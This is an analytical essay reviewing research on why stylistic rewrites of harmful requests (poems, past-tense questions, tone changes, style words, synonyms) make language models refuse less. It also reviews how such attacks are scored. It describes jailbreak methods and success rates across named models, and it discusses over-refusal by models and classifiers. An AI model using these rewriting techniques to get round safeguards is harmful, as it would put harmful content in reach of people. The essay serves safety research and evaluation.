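# Why stylistic rewrites defeat safety training, and how to test the rival explanations

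## The effect to be explained

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse certain requests, for example for help with building a weapon or defrauding someone. The models refuse fairly reliably when the request is in plain prose, but often much less reliably when the same request is in another style, such as verse or, in some experiments, the past tense.

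The main figures on verse come from *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025). A jailbreak is any input that gets a model past its refusals. The researchers gave 25 models 1,200 harmful requests, once in prose and once as poems. On average, the models gave a harmful answer to about 8% of the prose requests and 43% of the poems.

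A *stylistic rewrite* is a rewording meant to change how a request is put while keeping what it asks for, though turning a request into a poem can also blur it. Still, a model has to work out what a poem asks for before it can give a harmful answer, so it is odd that the model doesn't refuse the poem when it refuses the request in prose.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts each next piece of text well across an enormous body of web pages, books, code and other text. The model assigns a probability $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ to the piece $x_t$ given everything before it, and training lowers the average of $-\log p$. Nothing in that objective concerns harm. The text includes sonnets, song lyrics, contracts, chat slang and a good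 deal of chemistry, and the model becomes competent in all of them. After pretraining, the model can continue text but does not yet dependably answer questions, and it may follow a question with more questions.

Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, then usually has people or another model compare alternative answers so that further training can favor the better ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known version of this second step. The resulting model has a strong general tendency to do what the user asks, in whatever form the user asks for it.

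Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers often combine it with instruction tuning and use the same methods for both. They train the model on examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal, and they reward it for refusing. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model supplies much of the feedback by judging answers against a written list of principles. Developers also add harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so that the model does not learn to refuse a request because of a single word. Refusal examples are a small part of a model's total training data, and developers seldom publish them.

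A model can learn quite a narrow range of refusals. Of the 144 refusals without explanation that *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

### Scoring the answers

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. For a set $X$ of answers,

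$$\mathrm{ASR}(X)=\frac{\text{number of answers in } X \text{ that the judge labels unsafe}}{|X|}.$$

The judge is usually another language model with written instructions on what counts as unsafe. Searching the answers for stock phrases takes less compute but is much less reliable. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models in five wordings each and scored the answers both ways. The phrase search flagged under 1% of answers as unsafe, while the model judge flagged 8 to 13% on average, depending on the wording.

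Model judges make mistakes too, so careful studies check them against people. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues got a good kappa of 0.86 between their judge and a human annotator on whether an answer was unsafe. They got 0.67 between two model judges from different companies. Those two judges still agreed on 95% of 250 answers, but they disagreed on about 12, and each called only about 20 unsafe. Errors of that size hardly matter when the gap being measured is 35 percentage points, but they might account for the whole gap when it is two or three points.

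Judges also use different definitions of a successful attack. The judge in Zhou and colleagues' study assessed whether an answer gave operationally useful harmful content. Bisconti and colleagues counted such content as unsafe, but they also counted compliant engagement with a harmful request, which could include a reply that plays along but contains little anyone could use. ASRs from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

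ASR can fall even when a model refuses less often, because some answers neither refuse nor give harmful content. When Zhou and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 59% of them, down from 71% in the original English. Judging by refusals alone, one would conclude that translation made this model more dangerous, but its unsafe answers also fell, from 15% to 8%. A third of its answers to the Chinese requests neither refused nor gave harmful content.

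*Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request. Any measure of safety must account for it, because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives this reason in *Toward a safer future* (2026) for combining two rates into one score in its safety index: refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. Rewording can also increase over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rewordings to 250 harmless requests. Depending on the model, between 6 and 18% of these requests were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one new wording.

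### The poetry study

Bisconti and colleagues took their 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The requests cover twelve kinds of harm in equal numbers, from privacy violations to weapons. A language model turned each request into verse using a fixed procedure. The researchers then sent every prose request and every poem once, each in a single message, to the 25 models from nine providers, using each provider's default safety settings, and collected about 60,000 answers. Three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) judged each answer by majority vote, and five people checked the judges by labeling 600 of the answers.

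The average ASR rose from 8.08% to 43.07%. With about 30,000 answers in each condition, the difference is too large to be due to chance. ASR rose in all twelve categories of harm, by 25 to 45 percentage points, so the increase does not come from one badly guarded topic.

The size of the increase varied widely by provider. DeepSeek's models went from about 10% to 72%, OpenAI's from 1.8% to 8.7%, and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. In percentage points, the increases for OpenAI and Anthropic were small compared with DeepSeek's. But OpenAI's rate rose almost fivefold, which is close to the average ratio for the whole study. Whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resisted the effect or only started from a lower base depends on whether we compare percentage points or ratios, and an explanation of the effect should establish which comparison is right.

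One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed the opposite effect. It gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the prose requests and 0.6% of the poems, so "universal" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement. The model may have recognized the harmful requests despite the verse, or it may have been more likely to refuse strange poems in general. The study included no harmless poems, so it cannot show whether the models that resisted the harmful poems would also refuse harmless ones.

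It would be unwise to build an explanation on the trend Bisconti and colleagues also report, that smaller models resist better than larger ones from the same provider. The GPT-5 family fits the trend, with an ASR in verse of 6.1% for the full model, 3.7% for the mini version and 1.5% for the nano. But their own results contain clear counterexamples, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which had an ASR in verse of 23% at the smaller size and 9% at the larger.

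The researchers wrote another 20 poems themselves, and these drew harmful answers 62% of the time. The paper gives no rate for the same 20 requests in prose, so this result doesn't show how much the verse contributed. The comparison over 1,200 pairs is better evidence, though it tests only the kind of poem that one model writes.

A poem differs from a prose request in its meter, vocabulary and use of metaphor, and often in telling a little story. The study did not vary these features separately. Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote the study, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the group did not yet know whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor caused the effect.

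### Where late-2026 models stand

Newer models have superseded all 25 models in the study. The most recent ones tested included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By December 2026, their developers were offering GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family. No one appears to have rerun the prose–verse comparison on this newer generation, and the closest published figures cover jailbreaks in general.

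Most of those figures show progress. On its own tests of jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says the newer model handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in getting help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%.

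Models still differ in how well they resist attacks. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% on the most resistant of 24 models to 11.4% on the least resistant. The research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while breaking those on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Resistance can also decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks slip.

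All of these numbers are harder to use for studying causes because a commercial chatbot includes safeguards outside the model. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, starting with the model's trained refusals and followed by classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Classifiers can also refuse too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, acknowledges that they will continue to block some harmless uses. A refusal that a user sees may therefore come from a classifier, in which case it reveals little about what the model learned.

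The biosecurity group SecureBio found a case of this when it tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with and without the outside classifiers. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full production safeguards refused the requests in one of the tests, but an early version without the classifiers rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused them all. For a while, the product looked safe on that test even though the model inside it was not. The low late-2026 break rates are therefore good news about products, but they cannot show whether the gap between prose and verse has closed inside the models.

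### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models share one design, the transformer, and some explanations of the effect are claims about its parts.

A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, typically dozens. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small neural network (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector $h$. Each computes an update and adds it on:

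$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. A refusal begins when the model gives high probability to tokens like "I can't".

The attention part consists of many *attention heads* working side by side. For token $i$, a head computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the scores into weights:

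$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

It then brings in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, a head that puts more weight on some tokens must put less on others.

A *direction* is a vector $r$ of length 1 in the same space as $h$. The product $r\cdot h$ measures how far the model's internal state lies along it. A common way to find a direction is to run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average the vectors in each group and subtract one average from the other. If the result separates the two groups, it is a *harmfulness direction*. A direction is a *refusal direction* only if strengthening or removing it changes whether the model refuses. Researchers strengthen a direction by replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha r$ for some number $\alpha$. They remove it by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $r$,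 which leaves $h-(r\cdot h)\,r$. A model may have several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) studies eleven in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open-weight Google model, and tracks both refusal and over-refusal as $\alpha$ grows.

### Four explanations, and what would count as one

On the *distribution shift* account, refusal training used mostly plain prose, so a poem falls outside the inputs on which the model learned to refuse. On the *mismatched generalization* account, the model can still understand and answer requests in verse, but its refusals do not carry over to verse. On the *competing objectives* account, a poem strengthens the model's trained tendency to help or to continue the text until it outweighs the trained tendency to refuse. On the *attention dilution* account, the poem's other words take up attention, so the harmful words get too little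 weight to trigger a refusal.

Bisconti and colleagues attribute the concepts of mismatched generalization and competing objectives to a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, and they classify stylistic rewrites as mismatched generalization. Their conclusion mainly describes the effect as distribution shift. But they also state that their study does not identify the mechanism, which is the safer reading because all four accounts predict a higher attack success rate when prose becomes verse. More than one account can also be true. A model might have seen no harmful poems in refusal training and also give too little weight to the harmful words in them.

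A causal explanation must predict what happens to the refusals when researchers change the supposed cause and hold everything else fixed. If distribution shift is the cause, replacing some of the harmful prose in the refusal training with harmful verse should lower the ASR in verse. If attention dilution is the cause, restoring the attention weight on the harmful words should bring the refusals back. Many such experiments are *ablations*, in which researchers remove one element of a prompt, a model or a training set to see what changes.

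*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) applies the method to a related problem. The study first looked for features of requests that correlated with refusal. Because other features the requests shared could explain those correlations, it then edited four of the features in 116 requests and gave the old and new versions to the same eight models. Turning a request to do something into a question about whether doing it would be acceptable had the largest effect, raising refusals from 52% to 88%, with a 95% confidence interval on the difference of about 30 to 42 points. The models still recognized at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct.

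That is far stronger evidence than the correlation. But asking whether an act is acceptable is different from asking for it to be carried out, so the edit changed the task as well as the wording.

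## Whether style itself is the cause

In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, the edit that changed the task changed the refusal rate about as much as verse changed the attack success rate. Turning a request into a poem may also change the task, along with the vocabulary, the length and the meaning. Each of these is a *confound*, something that changes together with the supposed cause and could produce the effect by itself. If one of them causes most of the effect, the four explanations are wrong to attribute it to style.

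The misconduct study also shows how a confound can mislead. Models refused requests framed as improving a document about 7 points less often than other requests. But when the researchers changed only the stated goal, from misleading people to improving the document, refusals fell by just 3 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6, so the goal may have no effect.

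### What else changes when prose becomes verse

A poem about a crime seldom names the crime outright, so poems may get past safety training mainly because they leave out the words that trigger refusals. This can be tested by changing those words while keeping the style the same. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with eight open-weight models of up to 27 billion parameters. They replaced one word in each harmful request, typically the one that named the harm, with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The requests stayed in plain prose, but refusals still fell by 8 to 23 points, depending on the model. Editing alone did not explain the drop, because replacing a word unrelated to harm changed refusals by at most 2 points in a parallel test on harmless requests that the models had refused.

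So changing the vocabulary without changing the style can lower refusals a good deal. It is harder to say how much of the effect of verse this explains, because about a quarter of the harmful requests had no harmless-sounding synonym. A poem that avoids the harmful-sounding word in such a request has to describe the thing indirectly, which may also change the meaning. Even where a synonym existed, only language models checked that it preserved the meaning.

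Poems are also longer than prose requests. The 1,200 poems studied in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) were on average 3.3 times as long. Padding the prose with harmless text until it is as long as the poem would control for length. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) used such padding to test models that carry out tasks as agents, but their performance began to decline markedly at around 100,000 tokens, and a short poem has a few hundred at most. Neither of the two poetry studies reports a padded control.

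Both poetry studies have a definite weakness because the rewriting may have changed the task as well as the style. The appendix to Sorokoletova and colleagues' paper shows that the model that wrote the poems was told to write verse, disguise the request and ask for practical help. A prose request for something else could thus become a poem that indirectly asks for instructions. Bisconti and colleagues, who used the same benchmark and rewriting model, describe their own procedure as changing only the surface form. The obvious control is to give the rewriting model the same instructions without the requirement to write verse. If the disguised prose did as well as the poems, style would explain little of the poems' success.

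Bisconti and colleagues concede that turning prose into verse always changes its meaning a little. They checked that each poem still belonged to the same category of harm as its original, and discarded the few that did not (under 1%). But a category such as non-violent crime is broad, so a poem could pass the check even if it turned a question about a particular fraud into a vague musing on deceit. A stricter control would be to have people who have seen only the poem write down in prose what it asks for, then compare their version with the original request. Giving the model their version would also show whether it refuses the request when it is written in prose.

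A study of stylistic rewrites should also compare them with several plain paraphrases, not only with the original wording, because rewording alone can change how often a model refuses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested whether small models refuse more when the user claims a legal role. As a check, it also tested rewordings of two such claims that were meant to keep the same length and style. Llama's refusals differed by only one in 200, but Apertus's rose from 34 in 200 to 57 with one claim and from 29 to 55 with the other, increases of about 12 and 13 percentage points.

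### Taking the poems apart

Sorokoletova and colleagues tested one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. It gave harmful answers to 10.4% of 1,197 prose requests and 46.9% of the 1,200 poems. These rates are close to the averages over 25 models in the original study. Most of the paper analyzes the model's attention, but it begins with ablations of the prompts.

The researchers removed one poetic device at a time from poems that had drawn harmful answers, and added one at a time to prose requests that the model had refused. The devices included alliteration, inverted word order, rhyme, meter, stanza form and imagery, and each test used 30 prose–poem pairs. Adding or removing one device changed about 16% of the safety labels on average. For example, removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful answers.

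These are small numbers. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ cases, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

With 5 of 30 it runs from about 7% to 34%, and with 7 of 30 from about 12% to 41%.

The researchers conclude that no single device is necessary or sufficient. This seems right for rhyme. Even at the upper end of the first interval, about two thirds of the poems would still draw harmful answers without rhyme, and at the upper end of the second, most prose requests would still be refused with rhyme added. But 30 pairs are too few to rank the devices, since one that matters in a tenth of poems could easily give the same count as one that matters in a third. Estimating a share near 16% to within 5 points would take about 200 poems.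 Enough were available, since 563 of the poems had drawn harmful answers.

It is also unclear how many labels would have changed after an edit that left every device in place. Apertus's shift of 12 or 13 points after rewording alone is not much smaller than 16%. The poems in the removal tests were also chosen because they had succeeded. Some had presumably only just succeeded, and almost any edit to those might bring back a refusal. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to look less extreme the next time.

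Researchers can check for regression to the mean. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) also rewrote requests selected by how models had responded to them. From repeated responses to each original, the researchers estimated that about 29 of the 265 rewritten requests would get an answer every time if rewriting had no effect. In fact 263 did, so regression to the mean could not explain the result. The poem ablations produced an average change of 16%, which is too small to rule it out as confidently, so they need a similar check, or at least a set of edits that leave the poetic devices alone.

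Sorokoletova and colleagues looked at the seven prose requests that succeeded once they were rhymed, and concluded that rhyme was not the cause. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced explicit harmful words with milder ones. They then tested vocabulary directly. In one version they moved the explicit terms from the prose into the matching poem, and in another they substituted moderately neutral terms. Only moving the explicit terms changed the safety labels consistently. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found with single synonyms in prose, and the two results together make vocabulary the most worrying confound.

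Sorokoletova and colleagues think vocabulary is only part of the explanation, and that refusals fail when stylistic irregularities accumulate in a text that also avoids explicit terms. In one example, a poem still drew a harmful answer after they removed several of its poetic devices, and the model refused only once nearly all of them were gone. I give this less weight than the vocabulary test, if only because a text with so few poetic devices left has probably also gone back to plain words.

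### Adding and removing style phrases

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, came at the question from the other end. They noticed that many requests in safety benchmarks already contain a phrase about the form of the answer. A harmless example is "create a list of healthy snacks", which consists of a style phrase ("create a list of") and a subject ("healthy snacks"). They had GPT-4o strip such phrases from 2,134 harmful requests in seven benchmarks, using only words already in each request, and then put both versions to 36 models. *ASR inflation* is their name for the difference:

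$$\text{ASR inflation}=\mathrm{ASR}(\text{full requests})-\mathrm{ASR}(\text{requests without the style phrase}).$$

The difference was positive for 32 of the 36 models. A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.0002, which somewhat overstates the certainty because the models come from only seven families, and models in the same family tend to behave alike. Two other judge models showed much the same pattern as GPT-4o, the main judge.

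Stripping the phrase often removes the task as well. For example, "Healthy snacks" is not a request for anything. A harmful request to write a program can lose the words that ask for a program, and a question can turn into a command or a fragment. A model that receives a fragment has less to comply with, so its ASR may be low for reasons unrelated to style. Calling the difference "inflation" assumes that the stripped version gives the true rate, but one could equally say that stripping deflates the rate.

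Xiao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, adding each of six style phrases of their own to 50 harmful subjects. All six raised the average ASR, by between 1.5 and 29 points. Asking for a poem raised it by 10 points on average, but only 19 of the 36 models showed any increase. The test holds the subject and the added words constant but not the task, because a poem about a crime is a different product from an explanation of one, and a model might reasonably comply more often when asked for the poem. The manipulation also differs somewhat from the one in the poetry studies, where the request itself was in verse.

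The length of the style phrase seems to matter little. Across the requests, its correlation with ASR inflation was only 0.129, so length accounts for under 2% of the variation. These phrases were short, though, so the result does not show what happens when a request triples in length.

The cleanest evidence that style has an effect by itself comes from Zhang and colleagues. They added a single word to the end of each otherwise unchanged request, either one that names a literary manner or a neutral word of the same length. In Qwen3.5-4B, the style words lowered refusals more than the neutral words did, by about 19 points for harmful requests and by 30 points for harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Neither length nor the vocabulary of the request can explain this. Words the researchers had hand-picked to suggest an educational or professional purpose did not clearly lower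 refusals, so not just any friendly word produces the effect.

There are two reasons to interpret the 19 points cautiously. The researchers chose their ten style words by scanning about 70,000 words for the lowest scores on an internal measure linked to refusal, so a typical style word presumably has a smaller effect. The model also answered in the style each word named, so it treated the word as an instruction about the answer, which slightly changes the task.

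### Changes of tone

A style can also be a tone of voice. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tested 16 models on 512 harmful requests from three benchmarks, which GPT-4.1 had rewritten in eleven tones, such as polite, sad or angry. GPT-4.1 then put the rewritten requests back into neutral language. The table gives the ASR averaged over the models, and its third column gives the average for a single tone.

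| Benchmark | Original wording | Average single tone | Reported ASR with tones | After neutralizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 7.4% | 36.1% | 11.0% |
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 4.7% | 28.8% | 7.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 11.3% | 48.7% | 5.7% |

The average single tone did no better than the original wording on any of the three benchmarks, even though the reported rates suggest a large effect of tone. Most likely, the reported rate counts a request as a success if any of its eleven versions drew a harmful answer, which would give each request eleven chances with tones and one without. The single-tone figures may also pool GPT-4.1's rewrites with cruder ones from fixed templates, but even then, a single GPT-4.1 rewrite could not have succeeded more than about 15% of the time on average on HarmBench. Eleven neutral paraphrases might have done about as well as the eleven tones,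 but the study did not test them.

Neutralizing returned the ASR on HarmBench almost exactly to its original level, as one would expect if tone were the cause. On MultiJail it stayed a little higher. Panda and Rai regard the drop as causal evidence for style. But if the neutral version had only one chance per request instead of eleven, the lost chances would explain the drop. On JailbreakHub the neutral versions had a far lower ASR than the originals, so neutralizing must have removed more than the added tone. That benchmark draws on jailbreaks that people had used in practice, and GPT-4.1 may have removed those along with the tone. The ASR also measures how often models gave harmful answers, so it does not directly show whether they went back to refusing.

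### Errors in grading

Answers that neither refuse nor give harmful content can be very common. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) tested ten open-weight models on harmful requests in altered spelling or script. The models refused fewer than half of these requests, but gave specific harmful content in at most 4.5% of cases in any condition. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues used synonyms, models refused fewer harmful requests, but the judged harmfulness of the answers rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise may be small partly because they counted any answer containing a refusal as a refusal, even if the model then supplied the harmful content. Their result shows that vocabulary affects refusals, but not that a synonym would raise the ASR nearly as much as a poem does.

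Repeated attempts make grading errors worse. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, and a study counts a request as a success when any of $n$ answers gets flagged, the chance of a false success is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

provided the errors are independent. Panda and Rai compared their judge with human annotators and found false alarms in 1.5% of answers. At that rate, eleven harmless answers would produce a false success about 15% of the time, and a hundred would do so 78% of the time. Their judge missed harmful answers more often than it raised false alarms, in 6% of cases, but when any one of eleven answers is enough, a miss often makes no difference. They also checked the judge only on answers to the original requests, which leaves open how well it graded answers to the rewritten ones.

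*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of inflation in practice. The researchers compared several judges with more than 6,000 human labels on answers to jailbreaks, and the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. An attack that makes thousands of attempts per request gained disproportionately from false alarms. The result is less damning than it sounds, because people labeled only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The researchers suggest multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful.

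This inflation doesn't affect the main poetry figures, since Bisconti and colleagues sent each prompt once. Grading errors could create a gap between prose and verse in a single attempt only if the judge erred differently on the two sets of answers. That is possible because style can affect a judge's verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that rewriting answers as stories made some judges more likely to miss harm, with almost no effect on human judgments. If models answer poems in a more literary way, this error would hide part of the effect of verse. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a reply's tone changed at most 2.1% of verdicts, even with the more vulnerable of eight judges. Neither error seems to explain the 35-point increase with verse.

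The definition of harm is a bigger worry. Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably too low because they graded conservatively, but counting compliant engagement as unsafe pushes the rates up. Rewriting the judge's instructions might not fix this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models as judges and found that each largely applied its own standard of what is unsafe, whatever definition it was given. Sorokoletova and colleagues had people check all the answers from Qwen3-14B, and the gap between prose and verse was still 36 points, so mistakes by the judges cannot explain much of it. Finding out how many of those answers would help someone do harm would take a second round of human grading for specific, usable content.

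## The view that rewrites fall outside the safety data (distribution shift)

If style does weaken refusals, the simplest explanation is that the model never learned to refuse in that style. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in safety training and those a model meets in use. To define it formally, let $x$ be a request and $y$ the right response, either a refusal or an answer. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, count any difference between the two joint distributions as a shift:

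$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y)\neq P_{\text{use}}(x,y).$$

The joint distribution is the product of $P(x)$, how often each request occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$, the right response to it. For refusals, $P(y\mid x)$ should stay the same, because a request for help with fraud deserves a refusal whether it is written in verse or prose. Only $P(x)$ changes, when users send kinds of requests that the training data lacked. This would not harm a model that had learned $P(y\mid x)$ perfectly, but real models learn it from examples, and they learn it best where they have many.

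### Two versions: rarity and association

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate each input into core content $c$, which determines the right label, and attributes $a$, which should make no difference. Their subject is classifiers in general, such as programs that look for disease in chest X-rays, but style fits their description of an attribute. Bayes' rule then splits the prediction into three factors:

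$$P(y\mid c,a)=\frac{P(c\mid y)}{P(c)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,c)}{P(a\mid c)}\cdot P(y).$$

Let $y$ now mean that the request is harmful. The middle factor measures what the style adds once the content is known. If verse is equally common among harmful and harmless requests with the same content, the factor is 1 and a model can ignore the style.

In the *rarity* version of distribution shift, verse almost never appears in safety training, so the model has no good basis for deciding which requests in verse to refuse. In the *association* version, verse appears often enough, but mostly in harmless requests. The middle factor is then well below 1, and the model learns to treat verse as a sign of harmlessness. Yang and colleagues call this association a spurious correlation. They divide rarity into attribute imbalance, where there are few examples, and attribute generalization, where there are none.

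Both versions imply that the model saw few harmful poems, but they differ in how many harmless poems it saw. Suppose a training set has 10,000 prose requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and ten poems, one of them harmful. The model has seen only one refusal of a poem, but the harmful share is 10% in both styles, so verse is rare without being associated with harmlessness. Adding a thousand harmless poems would make verse more common and create that association.

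The distinction also affects the remedy. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets, and found that existing methods helped with some types of shift but not others.

### How a model could infer harmlessness from style

The association version is easiest to see with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose 10% of the plain requests in training are harmful but only 1% of the poems. A new request arrives whose content is 20 times as likely to occur in a harmful request as in a harmless one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm for the style by the evidence from the content:

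$$\text{plain: } \frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 20\approx 2.22,\qquad \text{poem: } \frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 20\approx 0.20.$$

The plain request's odds of 2.22 correspond to a 69% chance of harm, and the poem's odds of 0.20 to a 17% chance. A model that refuses whenever the chance exceeds 50% would refuse the plain request and answer the poem, even though it understood the content equally well in both.

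This inference is correct on the training data, where a poem with that content is less likely to be harmful. It fails when someone deliberately puts harmful requests into verse, as Bisconti and colleagues did, because every poem in the test is then harmful and the 1% no longer applies.

The example also implies that verse should have only a weak effect when a request's wording is explicit. The chance of harm exceeds one half only if the content favors harm by more than 9 to 1 in a plain request, or by more than 99 to 1 in a poem. If explicit wording favors harm by 1,000 to 1, the chance of harm is still 91% for the poem, and the model refuses it. This agrees with the finding of Sorokoletova and colleagues that moving explicit terms into a poem changed its safety label.

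### Familiar harmless styles

The two versions make different predictions for a style that is common in training but appears almost only in harmless requests, such as the wording of school exercises. If rarity is the problem, refusals should hold up well in such a style, but if the style's association with harmless requests is the problem, they should be weakest there. The association version also predicts that a style that appeared mainly in harmful requests should cause the model to refuse harmless requests written in it.

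In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a model that takes images as well as text answered some harmful questions and refused some harmless ones. In its safety data, over 80% of the safe questions began with "what", while "share" occurred only in unsafe ones. After training, the model refused nearly all the unsafe questions in their original wording. When the researchers reworded each question once to give it the opening typical of safe ones, the model gave harmful answers to 29% of them. Rewordings without that opening had little effect. The model also often refused harmless questions that had the opening typical of unsafe ones.

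The opening that weakened refusals was the most common one in the safe data, so rarity cannot explain the effect. But that opening was a single word, which is much less than a whole style, and a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may well learn cruder patterns than a commercial model does in its full training.

The evidence from ordinary language models is less clear. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model whose training data is public. They added a stock phrase from a set of reasoning exercises that contained no refusals to 1,000 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 40% to 2.5% when the phrase came first and to 13% when it came last. This fits the association version, since the model had never seen a refusal next to that phrase.

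Shaib and colleagues attribute the fall in refusals to syntax, the sequence of parts of speech that the phrase shares with others like it. Their figures suggest that the exact words mattered more. When they put other words into the same grammatical pattern, the model still refused 20 to 36% of the requests with the new phrase first and 26 to 55% with it last. The original phrase also gave the model a different task, so a response that only did that task would count as a failure to refuse. A stock phrase from math problems raised refusals to 48% when it came first and 65% when it came last. The association version predicts a fall here too, if the math problems were as free of refusals as the reasoning exercises.

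*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a related experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on data about invented people and varied how strongly the form of the question was associated with an attribute such as profession. The stronger the association, the less often the model declined questions about people it knew nothing about. This shows that a link between form and content in the training data can weaken a learned habit of declining to answer, although declining for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request.

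Xiao and colleagues propose the association version for style phrases, and the phrases that raised the attack success rate did overlap more with the OLMo models' tuning data. Testing it for verse requires comparing the share of harmful requests among the poems in a model's training set with the share among the prose. Researchers could calculate both shares for OLMo, but only the developer could do so for most commercial models.

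### The past-tense study

The strongest case for distribution shift comes from a rewording much simpler than verse. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted a success if any answer was harmful. They then repeated the test with the future tense. The table shows some of the results, as judged by GPT-4. All the models are now several generations old.

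| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 45% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |

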